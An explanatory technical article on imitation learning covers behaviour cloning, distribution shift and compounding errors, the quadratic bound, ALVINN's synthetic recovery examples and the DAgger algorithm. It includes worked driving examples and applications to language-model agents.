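# DAgger and its variants: how expert corrections on a learner's own states counter distribution shift, and where they fall short

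## Learning by imitation: the basic setting

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a method of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts for itself, an expert supplies the action the expert would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Researchers first applied the method to simulated driving and video games, and now apply the same idea to language models, including models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

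People turn to imitation when a task is easier to show than to specify. Most drivers could not write down the rule that turns a view of the road into a steering angle, but they can all drive while a computer records them. One of the earliest successes of this approach was ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University described in the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018). ALVINN used a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units to steer a vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels, and it drove across North America.

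### A car in its lane

Suppose the task is to keep a car in its lane at a fixed speed, with steering as the only control. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next: the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its heading, and the curve of the road ahead. An *action* is a steering command, for example a number from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the car issues five of them a second. Each action leads to a new state. The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, assumes that the new state depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps on chance, not on earlier states or actions.

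A real car receives an *observation*, here a camera picture, rather than the state itself. A single frame doesn't show how fast the car is drifting sideways, so two different states can look identical. The usual fix is to give the policy the last few frames or to use a network with memory. Santana (2025), in the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that imitation algorithms run unchanged with observations in place of states, though missing information can hurt performance. Santana uses "state" for both, which is mostly harmless unless the expert can see something that the learner can't.

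A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy gives one action per state, $\pi(s) = a$. A stochastic policy gives a probability to each possible action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Let a policy drive for a while and the result is a *trajectory*, the sequence

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_T, a_T),$$

whose number of steps $T$ is the *horizon*. Ten minutes of driving at five decisions a second gives $T = 3000$.

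To say how well a policy drives, one needs a *cost*. Ross and colleagues write $C(s,a)$ for the expected immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, with values between 0 and 1, and $C_\pi(s)$ for its average over the actions that $\pi$ might choose. The total cost of a policy over the whole run is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\left[C_\pi(s)\right] = T\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\left[C_\pi(s)\right].$$

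Here $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has driven up to that point, and $d_\pi$ is the average of these distributions over the run. If the cost is 1 when the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise, $J$ is the expected number of steps spent outside the lane. A policy that spends 1% of its steps outside the lane has $J = 30$ over the ten minutes.

The subscript on $d_\pi$ matters in what follows because it shows that the distribution of states depends on the policy. The policy chooses actions, and those actions move the car. A driver who tends to wander therefore sees the same road from different positions than a steady driver does.

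Imitation learning is appealing largely because it can do without the cost function $C$. Ross and colleagues instead have the learner minimise a *surrogate loss* $\ell(s, \pi)$, which measures how far the policy's choice in state $s$ differs from the expert's. The hope is that a policy that rarely disagrees with a good driver will also rarely leave the lane. Whether it does depends on the states in which the disagreement is measured.

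### Supervised learning and behaviour cloning

Supervised learning fits a function to labelled examples, which are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of inputs and correct outputs. A loss measures the gap between the function's prediction and the label, and training adjusts the function until the average loss over the examples is small. For example, a program can learn to recognise road signs from photographs labelled with the signs' names.

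Low error on the training photographs is only useful if it carries over to new ones. The usual argument that it does assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. This is often close enough to true for road signs. In particular, misreading one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

*Behaviour cloning* applies supervised learning to an expert's demonstrations. The expert performs the task several times while a computer records each state and the action that followed. The programmer then splits the trajectories into state–action pairs, shuffles them, and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. For a continuous action such as steering, the usual loss is the squared difference between the expert's action and the policy's. If the expert steered 0.2 and the policy proposes 0.3, the loss is 0.01. For discrete actions, the usual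 loss is $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, where $a$ is the expert's action. A policy that gives this action a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3.

The first DAgger paper includes a case close to the running example. A person drove a kart around a track in the computer game Super Tux Kart with an analogue joystick. The program shrank each screen image to 25 by 19 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and fitted a linear function from the resulting 1,425 numbers to the joystick position. One lap yielded about 1,000 labelled examples, which is a little over three minutes of play at five decisions a second.

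Written out, behaviour cloning looks for

$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{sup}} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s, \pi)\right],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\Pi$ is the class of policies available to the learner. In the kart example $\Pi$ contains only linear functions of pixel colours, so even its best member may disagree with the human in some places, however many laps the human drives.

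The formula averages over $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution of states that the expert visits. After training, however, the learner drives, and its steering determines what the camera records next. Training and test examples then come from different distributions, and small errors can compound as they take the car to views that no demonstration contains.

### Who the expert is

In imitation learning, an expert is anything that can produce a good action for a given state. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as one or more proficient agents, human or not. The survey gives mostly practical reasons for training a learner that usually will not outperform the expert. The learner can act when a human expert is unavailable, and if the expert is a slow algorithm, the learner can be a small network that responds quickly.

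The cost of a label varies enormously between experts. A human driver who produces five labels a second while driving gives 18,000 an hour, but that hour is expensive. People are also inconsistent, and may take the same bend differently on two occasions. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, a study of scheduling and similar problems, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) give cost and inconsistency as the standard drawbacks of human experts.

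Gawas and colleagues prefer algorithmic experts, which can produce many consistent labels, although each label requires solving an optimisation problem. In their test case, assigning arriving patients to physicians, the expert is a solver that finds a good assignment at every decision. Such solvers can take seconds or minutes, while a trained policy needs milliseconds. When Gawas and colleagues let the solver stop within 2% of the optimum, the demonstrations were about as good as near-optimal ones and took roughly half the computation.

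A planner may also have information that the learner lacks. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. from features of the screen image, with a planning algorithm as the expert. The planner had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact result of each sequence of button presses. Its labels were excellent, but the screen may not have contained enough information for the policy to reproduce them.

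With language models, the expert is often a larger model, which can provide labels with little computation. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines had a large model (the teacher) grade text written by a smaller one (the student). The teacher reads the text in a single pass, without writing any itself, and returns the probability it would have given to each token (a word or word fragment), so every token gets its own label. In one experiment on mathematical problems, the teacher and student used about the same amount of computation, with the teacher counted as a model with 32 billion parameters and the student as one with 8 billion.

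The larger model costs more to use when it has to act instead of grade. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had expert models work through software repairs one step at a time. Their main expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but to keep the experiments affordable, they used an open model with 32 billion parameters as the expert for the smaller of their two students.

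Labels differ in content as well as in the effort needed to collect them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the example of a car at a junction. A *hard label* records only that the expert turned right. A *soft label* records that the expert put 80% on right and 20% on left, from which the learner can infer that left was also a reasonable option. A human driver gives hard labels, while a neural network can give soft ones with no extra work. Training on soft labels is called distillation, which is where the terms "teacher" and "student" come from. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis avoid both terms for that reason, but work on language models largely uses them interchangeably with "expert" and "learner".

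### A language model as the driver

Lauffer and colleagues study a language model that works as an *agent*: it receives a description of a bug in a body of code, then reads files, runs tests, edits the code and finally submits a fix. This looks very unlike steering, but the same terms apply. A trajectory alternates between turns of the environment and turns of the agent,

$$H = (E_1, A_1, E_2, A_2, \ldots, E_h, A_h).$$

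Each action $A_i$ consists of written reasoning followed by a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The environment runs the call and returns the output as the agent's next observation. Fixing a hard bug can take up to 80 turns.

The true state here includes every file on the disk, but the agent sees only what its commands have printed, so it acts on the whole record of the run so far. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines the policy as a map from this history to a probability distribution over actions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of research agents, treats the task prompt plus the conversation history as the state and the tools as part of the environment. Some agents can also edit their own state. In *DeepAgent* (2025), one action compresses the history into a summary, and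 the next state starts from that summary.

The size of a step is partly a choice. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, treat each token as a step in text generation, so the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. A run of 80 turns with 250 tokens each has a horizon of 80 if each turn is a step and 20,000 if each token is. The horizon appears in most of the theory of imitation, so it helps to check whether an author counts turns or tokens.

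If all that matters is whether the repaired code passes its tests, the cost is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1 if the code fails and 0 otherwise, so $J$ is the probability of failure.

Behaviour cloning also carries over almost unchanged. The expert model attempts many tasks, and the experimenters keep the attempts that pass the tests. Each agent turn in those attempts becomes a training example, in which the learner is trained to predict what the expert wrote next from the history up to that point. Practitioners call this supervised fine-tuning.

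An agent's history contains all of its earlier reasoning, including mistakes, whereas the car's camera picture contains no trace of what the driver was thinking a minute ago. If the model's third turn wrongly places the bug in a certain file, that statement is still part of its input in the fortieth turn.

### Whose states?

Data are *on-policy* when their states come from the policy being trained, and *off-policy* when the states come from anywhere else. A recording of the expert's driving is off-policy for the learner. Strictly, a recording of the learner's own driving from last week is also off-policy if the learner has trained since. An expert who relabels that recording improves the labels, but the states are still those of last week's learner. Song and Zheng keep to this strict usage and also distinguish "off-policy" from "offline", which means only that the learner works from a fixed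 collection of data.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward that reflects how well it did, and shifting it towards behaviour that earns more reward. Nobody shows the policy the right action, and on a long task the only reward may come at the end.

Thinking Machines compares the options to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing many games without a coach, where beginners face positions from their own play but find out only whether they won. Imitation from recordings is like watching a grandmaster, whose every move is instructive but made in positions that beginners will rarely reach. Beginners would presumably prefer a strong player who comments on their own moves.

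In the notation above, that wish amounts to a change of subscript. Behaviour cloning minimises disagreement with the expert over $d_{\pi^*}$, the expert's states. What one would like to minimise is disagreement over the learner's states,

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\left[\ell(s, \pi)\right].$$

This is a harder problem because $d_\pi$ changes whenever the policy does, and because the expert has to label situations that it did not get itself into. The expert doesn't have time to label every possible state, so every method needs a way to decide which states the expert labels and who chooses them. In behaviour cloning, the expert labels the states it reaches through its own driving, while in DAgger it labels the states the learner reaches. Alternatively, a human supervisor could take the wheel when the car starts to wander, or the learner could ask for help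 when it is unsure.

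## Distribution shift and compounding errors

The kart policy from the first DAgger paper fell off the track three or four times a lap. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) rules out two ordinary explanations. Linear policies trained on different data hardly ever fell off, so a linear policy was not too simple to steer the kart. The policy's error on held-out laps was close to its training error, and no number of extra human laps stopped the falls, so the data set was not too small either. The policy predicted the human's steering well where the human drove, but its own steering took it to other places.

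### Two distributions of states

*Distribution shift* is the difference between $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution of the expert's states, and $d_{\hat\pi}$, the distribution of the trained policy's own. Because of it, the same policy has two error rates:

$$\epsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s,\hat\pi)\right], \qquad \epsilon' = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi}}\left[\ell(s,\hat\pi)\right].$$

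Let $\ell$ be the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 when it doesn't. Then $\epsilon$ is the fraction of the expert's states in which the learner would act differently from the expert, and $\epsilon'$ is the same fraction for the learner's own states. Recordings of the expert only measure $\epsilon$, even if they were held out from training.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, measure the shift by the largest ratio between the two distributions,

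$$C = \max_s \frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)},$$

which gives $\epsilon' \le C\epsilon$. Suppose a learner spends 10% of its time a metre off centre, where the expert spends 0.1%. The ratio there is 100, so a tiny contribution to $\epsilon$ can be a large contribution to $\epsilon'$. If the expert never goes a metre off centre, the ratio is infinite, and $\epsilon$ puts no limit at all on how badly the learner behaves there.

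Distribution shift is a different problem from a lack of data. With few demonstrations, the training error is a poor estimate of $\epsilon$, but this can be detected with held-out demonstrations and fixed by collecting more. More demonstrations from the same expert add no data on states that the expert never visits. The two problems interact, however, because a learner with $\epsilon = 0$ never leaves the expert's states. More data can therefore remove the shift indirectly, if the policy class contains the expert's policy and the learner can find it.

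The world can also change between training and use. If the demonstrations come from dry roads and the car then drives on ice, each steering command has a new effect, and even the expert would end up in unfamiliar states. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) treats this case, with a learner that may stop partway through a run when conditions have changed. To distinguish this kind of shift from one caused by the learner, one can have the expert drive under test conditions. If the expert still sees the states in the demonstrations, the world has not changed and the learner has caused the shift.

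The learner's actions can affect its inputs in more than one way. Steering moves the car, which changes the image. Some policies also receive their own previous action as an input. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a yellow light. Human drivers rarely switch pedals, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. If the driver in the recordings switches once every hundred steps, a policy that simply repeats the last action has an error rate of only 1%, but it is useless. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. In 2019, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine attributed such failures to confusion about what causes the expert's actions. Because the learner could observe every relevant variable in the tasks studied, Spencer and colleagues instead see the failures as distribution shift, made worse by limited data or too restricted a policy class.

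### The quadratic bound

How much damage can the shift do? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the standard answer. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the expert is deterministic, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

In the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*, Sokolov (2018) goes through the proof by asking at each step whether the learner has already made a mistake.

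Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in a state from $d_{\pi^*}^t$, the expert's distribution at step $t$. The average of $\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_T$ is $\epsilon$. Now imagine the learner and the expert starting from the same state and meeting the same chance events. As long as the learner has always picked the expert's action, it is exactly where the expert would be. Its first mistake must therefore happen in a state that the expert also reaches, and the chance that this happens at step $i$ is at most $\epsilon_i$. Adding these chances gives

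$$P(\text{some mistake by step } t) \le \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \cdots + \epsilon_t.$$

This sum grows with every step and limits how far apart the two state distributions can be, which differ only in runs that already contain a mistake.

Next, consider the cost at step $t$. If the learner has made no mistake so far, it pays what the expert pays. If it has, it pays at most 1, because no step costs more. Its expected cost at step $t$ thus exceeds the expert's by at most $\epsilon_1 + \cdots + \epsilon_t$. Summing over the whole run,

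$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i = \sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\epsilon_i \le T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\epsilon_i = T^2\epsilon.$$

The square appears because the first mistake could happen at any of $T$ steps, and a mistake at step $i$ can spoil all $T-i+1$ steps from there to the end, so earlier mistakes can do more damage. If the error rate is the same at every step, the double sum is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half of $T^2\epsilon$.

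Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, reached a similar result at about the same time by counting whole runs. At most a fraction $T\epsilon$ of runs contain a mistake, and each of those loses at most $T$. They also covered experts who vary their actions at random, whom a deterministic learner can't match exactly. Their guarantee for such experts has $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in place of $\epsilon$, which makes the bound on the loss about 63 times larger at an error rate of one in a thousand.

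### Fifty steps at one error in a thousand

With $T = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\epsilon = 0.05$ if mistakes were independent, as they are when a program labels unrelated photographs. The bound allows up to $T^2\epsilon = 2.5$, fifty times as many.

Kääriäinen gave a concrete case in 2006, which Ross and colleagues cite. A program labels a sequence with 0s and 1s, one item at a time, using the previous label as a clue. In training, the previous label is always the correct one, and the program errs with probability $\epsilon$. In use, the previous label is the program's own. (Research on language models calls this mismatch exposure bias.) Sokolov works out the simplest version, in which all the correct labels are the same and the program repeats the previous label with probability $1-\epsilon$ and switches with probability $\epsilon$. After a wrong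 label, the program keeps repeating it until another switch happens to undo the damage. The chance of a wrong label after $t$ steps is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\right],$$

and summing over $t$ from 1 to $T$ gives the expected number of wrong labels,

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With the numbers above, this is about 1.23. By the fiftieth step, the chance of a wrong label has risen to 4.8%, although the program is still wrong only 0.1% of the time when the previous label is correct.

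Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, describe a slightly gloomier learner, which gets everything wrong after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $T-t+1$ steps, for an expected total of 1.25. Doubling the length of the task shows the difference in growth:

| Expected mistakes at $\epsilon = 0.001$ | $T = 50$ | $T = 100$ |
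|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, $T\epsilon$ | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Kääriäinen's sequence | 1.23 | 4.73 |
| Everything wrong after the first mistake | 1.25 | 4.89 |
| The bound, $T^2\epsilon$ | 2.50 | 10.00 |

The runs behind these averages vary widely. For the learner that never recovers, about 95% of the 50-step runs contain no mistakes and the other 5% contain about 26 on average, so someone who tests only a handful of runs could easily miss the problem.

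The bound $T^2\epsilon$ is also informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/T$, because a learner can't make more than $T$ mistakes in $T$ steps. For the ten-minute drive with 3,000 steps, the learner would have to disagree with the expert less than once in 3,000 decisions.

### Where the worst case comes from

Kääriäinen's sequence reaches about half of the bound. An example from Ross and Bagnell, which Sokolov also presents, reaches all of it. In driving terms, the car starts at a junction, and the expert always takes the correct road and stays on it for the rest of the run. A wrong road also leaves the junction and requires different actions. The expert would know those actions but never demonstrates them, because it never takes that road.

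Suppose the learner takes the wrong road 5% of the time and always copies the expert on the correct one. The junction is one of 50 steps, so the learner's average error on the expert's states is $0.05/50 = 0.001$. Suppose also that on the wrong road it uses the actions that suit the correct road, so every step there is a mistake. Its expected number of mistakes is then $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$, which is exactly $T^2\epsilon$.

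The example works because $\epsilon$ gives the wrong road zero weight. A learner that drove perfectly on that road after the wrong turn would have the same $\epsilon$. The bound must hold for both learners, so it has to assume the maximum loss at every step after the first mistake. This worst case comes from having no information about how the learner behaves once it has left the expert's states. With such information, one can often prove a tighter bound, and later theory makes the bound less pessimistic in several ways.

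Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a single demonstration in this example passes through the junction and shows the correct turn, so behaviour cloning would copy the expert perfectly. The example shows that a policy with a low $\epsilon$ can be this bad, but not that a sensible algorithm would produce one. They close this gap with a harder construction. For any algorithm that learns from $N$ demonstrations, there is a task with $|S|$ states on which the expected loss is at least of order $|S|T^2/N$. The loss comes from states missing from the data, where the learner has to guess because it knows neither the expert's action nor where any action leads. Behaviour cloning matches this rate when the expert is deterministic. Even an algorithm that can query the expert during $N$ runs of its own can't improve on this rate in the worst case, so interaction with the expert only helps on tasks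 with more favourable structure.

### Errors that die out and errors that grow

The most useful structure is a tendency for errors to shrink over time. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and suppose that each step multiplies it by a factor $a$, which depends on both the shape of the road and the driver's corrections. A road shaped like a shallow gutter pushes the car back towards the middle. With $a = 0.5$, an error of 10 cm shrinks to 0.3 cm after five steps. On a road shaped like a ridge, the car rolls further from the middle unless the driver steers back. With $a = 1.2$, the same error grows to 3.8 metres after twenty steps, enough to take the car off the road.

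If each mistake in the 50-step example spoiled three steps before the learner recovered, the expected number of bad steps would be about $3T\epsilon = 0.15$ instead of 1.25. Bagnell therefore suggests treating $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long the effects of a mistake can last, instead of the literal number of decisions. A ten-minute drive in which every wobble fades within two seconds behaves more like a long series of ten-step tasks.

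Whether a mistake's effects fade depends on both the environment and the learner. If a car brakes at a green light because it braked a moment ago, it could recover by accelerating, as any human driver would, but the learner has never seen an example of this. Extra instruction can teach it to recover. No driver can recover after going over a cliff, so in that case extra instruction can help only by preventing the original mistake.

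A learner can even destabilise a system that would settle down if left alone. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially fast, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The $T^2\epsilon$ bound is little use when actions are continuous, because it counts steering 0.2001 instead of 0.2 as a full mistake, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1. If errors are measured by their size instead, then in the worst case a smooth, deterministic learner's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with $T$.

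The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and too few demonstrations for the learner to tell them apart. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but not the other. Applying no control would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any policy the learner derives from the data destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a system, policies that applied no control or random control made larger errors at first, but their errors didn't accumulate, and they eventually did better than every learned policy.

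In experiments on trained systems, the amount of compounding ranges from almost none to a great deal. In 2021 Spencer and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each. On one simulated running robot the clone scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487, and on the worst of the seven tasks it scored 3,353 against 4,186. They concluded that these tasks were too easy to reveal the problem because the learner could represent the expert's policy, which left little initial error to compound.

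More recent work has used tasks on which the learner can't match the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) covers simulated robots that receive incomplete observations, with horizons from 50 to 450 steps. The gap between the clones and the expert grew strongly with the horizon. An earlier study of similar tasks, in which the learner could represent the expert, found little such growth, which suggests that the learner's limitations are a more important cause than the number of demonstrations. But the amount of data still matters. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines why some robots do better when they carry out several actions before looking again. In that study, compounding errors played a significant part only with the smallest data set, of 100 demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still lists as a weakness of every variant of behaviour cloning that the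 learner reaches states the demonstrations don't cover.

### ALVINN's missing examples

Distribution shift has affected neural networks that drive from the start. The first version of Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN learned from 1,200 artificial road images and drove a van at 3.5 miles per hour along a 400-metre path through the woods. But when the artificial roads were straighter than the real one, a sharp bend confused the network. This shift came from the difference between the simulated and real roads, not from the network's own driving.

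Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, then switched to training it on real roads. His 1991 paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described how the network could learn while a person drove the van. He saw two difficulties. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the network would have no examples of getting back there after straying. And a long straight stretch would fill the training data with nearly identical images, until the network forgot how to steer around bends and always went straight ahead.

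Pomerleau used software to generate the missing examples of recovery. For each camera image, the program created 14 more, seven to each side, showing what the camera would have seen if the van had been off its path by up to 1.75 metres, in steps of 25 cm. It shifted nearby parts of the road further than distant ones to keep the perspective correct, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to allow for each displacement. This gave the network labelled examples of recovery without the driver having to swerve.

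To deal with the forgetting, the program kept a store of 200 road scenes. The 15 new pictures replaced the ten scenes that the network handled best and five chosen at random. The random replacements kept the store from filling with scenes in which the driver had steered badly. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

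Pomerleau added states with little or no weight under $d_{\pi^*}$ and supplied actions for them. He could do this because he could guess how the network would go wrong, and because simple geometry gave both the new image and the correct steering. Few tasks meet both conditions. A coding agent, for example, can also drift off course, but no comparable formula gives what its screen would show after a plausible wrong edit, or what an expert would type next.

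## The DAgger algorithm

DAgger does without guesses like Pomerleau's about how a learner will go wrong. The learner drives, strays in whatever way it does, and the expert supplies the right action for each state the car reaches. Ross and colleagues wrote this as a short loop around an ordinary supervised learning program:

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$ from the class $\Pi$.
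2. In round $i$, drive with the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the learner does.
3. For every state $s$ on these runs, record the pair $(s, \pi^*(s))$, the state together with the expert's action.
4. Add the new pairs to $\mathcal{D}$.
5. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$.
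6. After $N$ rounds, return whichever $\hat\pi_i$ does best on validation.

Step 3 applies whether the learner or the expert chose the action. If the learner steers right where the expert would have steered left, the car goes right and the program stores "left". The program never stores the learner's action, which affects the dataset only through the states that follow.

Step 5 is behaviour cloning on a different set of states, so it can use any existing method for fitting a policy. The expert shares control only during data collection, and the returned policy acts alone.

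### Three rounds on a short road

Suppose a driver makes one steering decision at each of ten steps along a road. The car can be at offset 0 (the centre of the lane), offset 1 (half a metre to the right) or offset 2 (a metre to the right, with two wheels over the line). Steering left moves the car one place to the left. The road is straight except at steps 5 and 6, where a left-hand bend carries the car one place to the right unless the driver steers left. The expert always picks the action that leaves the car nearest the centre.

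The learner is deliberately crude. Its only input is the offset, so it can't tell a bend from a straight. At each offset it chooses the most common label recorded there, and if there are no labels, it uses those from the nearest offset that has some. The expert drives for the whole first round ($\beta_1 = 1$), and the learner drives in every later round. In the table, S means straight and L means left.

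| Round | Driver | Offset at steps 1 to 10 | Expert's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | S S S S L L S S S S |
| 2 | $\hat\pi_2$ | 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 2 2 2 | S S S S L L L L L L |
| 3 | $\hat\pi_3$ | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | S S S S L L L S S S |

Round 1 gives ten labels, all for states at the centre, and eight of them are S, so the resulting policy, $\hat\pi_2$, goes straight everywhere. In round 2 the car misses the bend, ends up with two wheels over the line and stays there. That run adds five states away from the centre, all labelled L, so $\hat\pi_3$ steers left at offsets 1 and 2. In round 3 the car still drifts at the start of the bend but is back in the centre by step 8.

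After three rounds the dataset holds 23 labels at offset 0 (19 S and 4 L), three at offset 1 and four at offset 2. Training on it gives the same policy again, so further rounds change nothing. No number of extra expert laps would have produced this policy, because each lap adds only eight more S labels and two more L labels at the centre.

The example also shows how to do the validation in step 6. On the expert's own run, $\hat\pi_2$ and $\hat\pi_3$ each disagree with the expert at two steps out of ten. On the runs they drive themselves, $\hat\pi_2$ disagrees at six steps and $\hat\pi_3$ at one. A held-out recording of the expert can't distinguish the policy that leaves the lane from the one that doesn't, so each candidate has to drive while the expert labels the states it visits. The later policy is usually better, but a round isn't guaranteed to improve it, so the program compares them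 all.

The learner's one remaining error is going straight at step 5, which it does every time because its input doesn't distinguish that step from the four before it. DAgger has taught it to recover afterward, but it would still make the error however many labels it received.

### Why old data stay

DAgger keeps training on states that earlier, worse policies reached, even though the aim is a policy that does well on its own states. $\hat\pi_3$ never visits offset 2, partly because of what it learned from round 2. If DAgger trained only on the newest data, a good policy would produce a round of nearly faultless driving, and the next policy, trained on that round alone, would be about as bad at recovering from mistakes as a behaviour clone. ALVINN's forgetting on long straight roads was a similar problem.

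The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Bagnell, Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) give a further reason, which is that each new round makes up a smaller fraction of the total data. If all rounds are the same size, the second makes up half of the data when it is added and the twentieth makes up 5%, so the policy should change less and less from one round to the next. Once it has nearly stopped changing, the next policy will reach the same states that recent policies reached. DAgger's formal guarantee depends on this kind of stability.

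Osa and colleagues point out that gradient descent, which adjusts the existing policy slightly with each new batch, can achieve the same guarantee as storing all the data and refitting on it. For a large neural network, this often takes less compute.

### How much the expert should drive

With $\beta_1 = 1$, the expert chooses every action in round 1, so the initial policy $\hat\pi_1$ can be arbitrary. Round 1 is then plain behaviour cloning, and DAgger begins round 2 with the cloned policy.

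There is a case for letting the expert drive part of the time in later rounds. A policy trained on one lap makes many mistakes, and some take the car to places that a better policy will never reach. Labeling those places takes the expert as much work as labeling any others. Sharing control with the expert keeps the car closer to where a competent policy will drive.

The drawback is that the states then come from the mixture of expert and learner, not from the learner alone. If the expert had acted with probability 0.5 at each step of round 2 in the example, there is a 1/4 chance that it would have steered at both steps of the bend. The car would then have stayed in the centre, and the round would have repeated round 1 exactly. Even a small $\beta$ has a large effect over a long run. With $\beta = 0.1$, only about 0.5% of 50-step runs contain no expert action.

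So $\beta$ has to fall, though Ross and colleagues require only that its average over the rounds approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The schedule $\beta_i = p^{\,i-1}$ with $p < 1$, for example, meets this condition. The expert's share of the steps halves each round when $p = 0.5$, but when $p = 0.9$ the expert still takes 13.5% of the steps in the twentieth round and 44% of all steps over the twenty rounds.

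The simplest schedule is $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_i = 0$ for every later round. It leaves nothing to tune, and from the second round on, the learner reaches every state in the new data unaided. Ross and colleagues write that this schedule often performs best in practice, though in the one comparison they report, the schedules performed almost equally well.

### What came before

In the 2010 paper that contains the quadratic bound, Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two ways for the learner to influence which states the expert labels.

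*Forward training* learns a separate policy for each time step. The expert first labels the starting states, and the program trains $\pi_1$ on them. It then runs $\pi_1$ for one step, asks the expert what to do in the resulting states, and trains $\pi_2$ on the answers, and so on up to $\pi_T$. Each policy trains on exactly the distribution of states it will face in use, because the policies before it are already final. This removes the distribution shift completely, but it requires training $T$ policies in strict order, and the result isn't usable until the last one is trained. For the ten-minute drive, that means 3,000 policies. If every round has to start from the beginning of the road, collecting one label for each policy takes about 250 hours of driving. The policy for step 1,700 also doesn't benefit from what the policy for step 1,699 has learned about bends.

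The other approach keeps a single controller that draws at random from several policies. It goes back to SEARN, which Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, developed for tasks such as tagging each word in a sentence with its part of speech. A program that tags from left to right uses its earlier tags as clues, so it faces the same problem as Kääriäinen's sequence labeller. SEARN starts with a policy that reads the correct answers off the training data. In each round it runs the current policy $h$ on every sentence, stops at each word, tries every possible tag there, and lets $h$ finish the sentence. The cost of tag $a$ in state $s$ is the extra loss compared with the best alternative,

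$$\ell_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid a \text{, then } h] - \min_{a'}\mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid a' \text{, then } h].$$

The program trains a new classifier to keep these costs low and mixes it into the old policy. At each decision, the mixture uses the new classifier with a small probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. After the last round, the program removes the answer-reading policy from the mixture.

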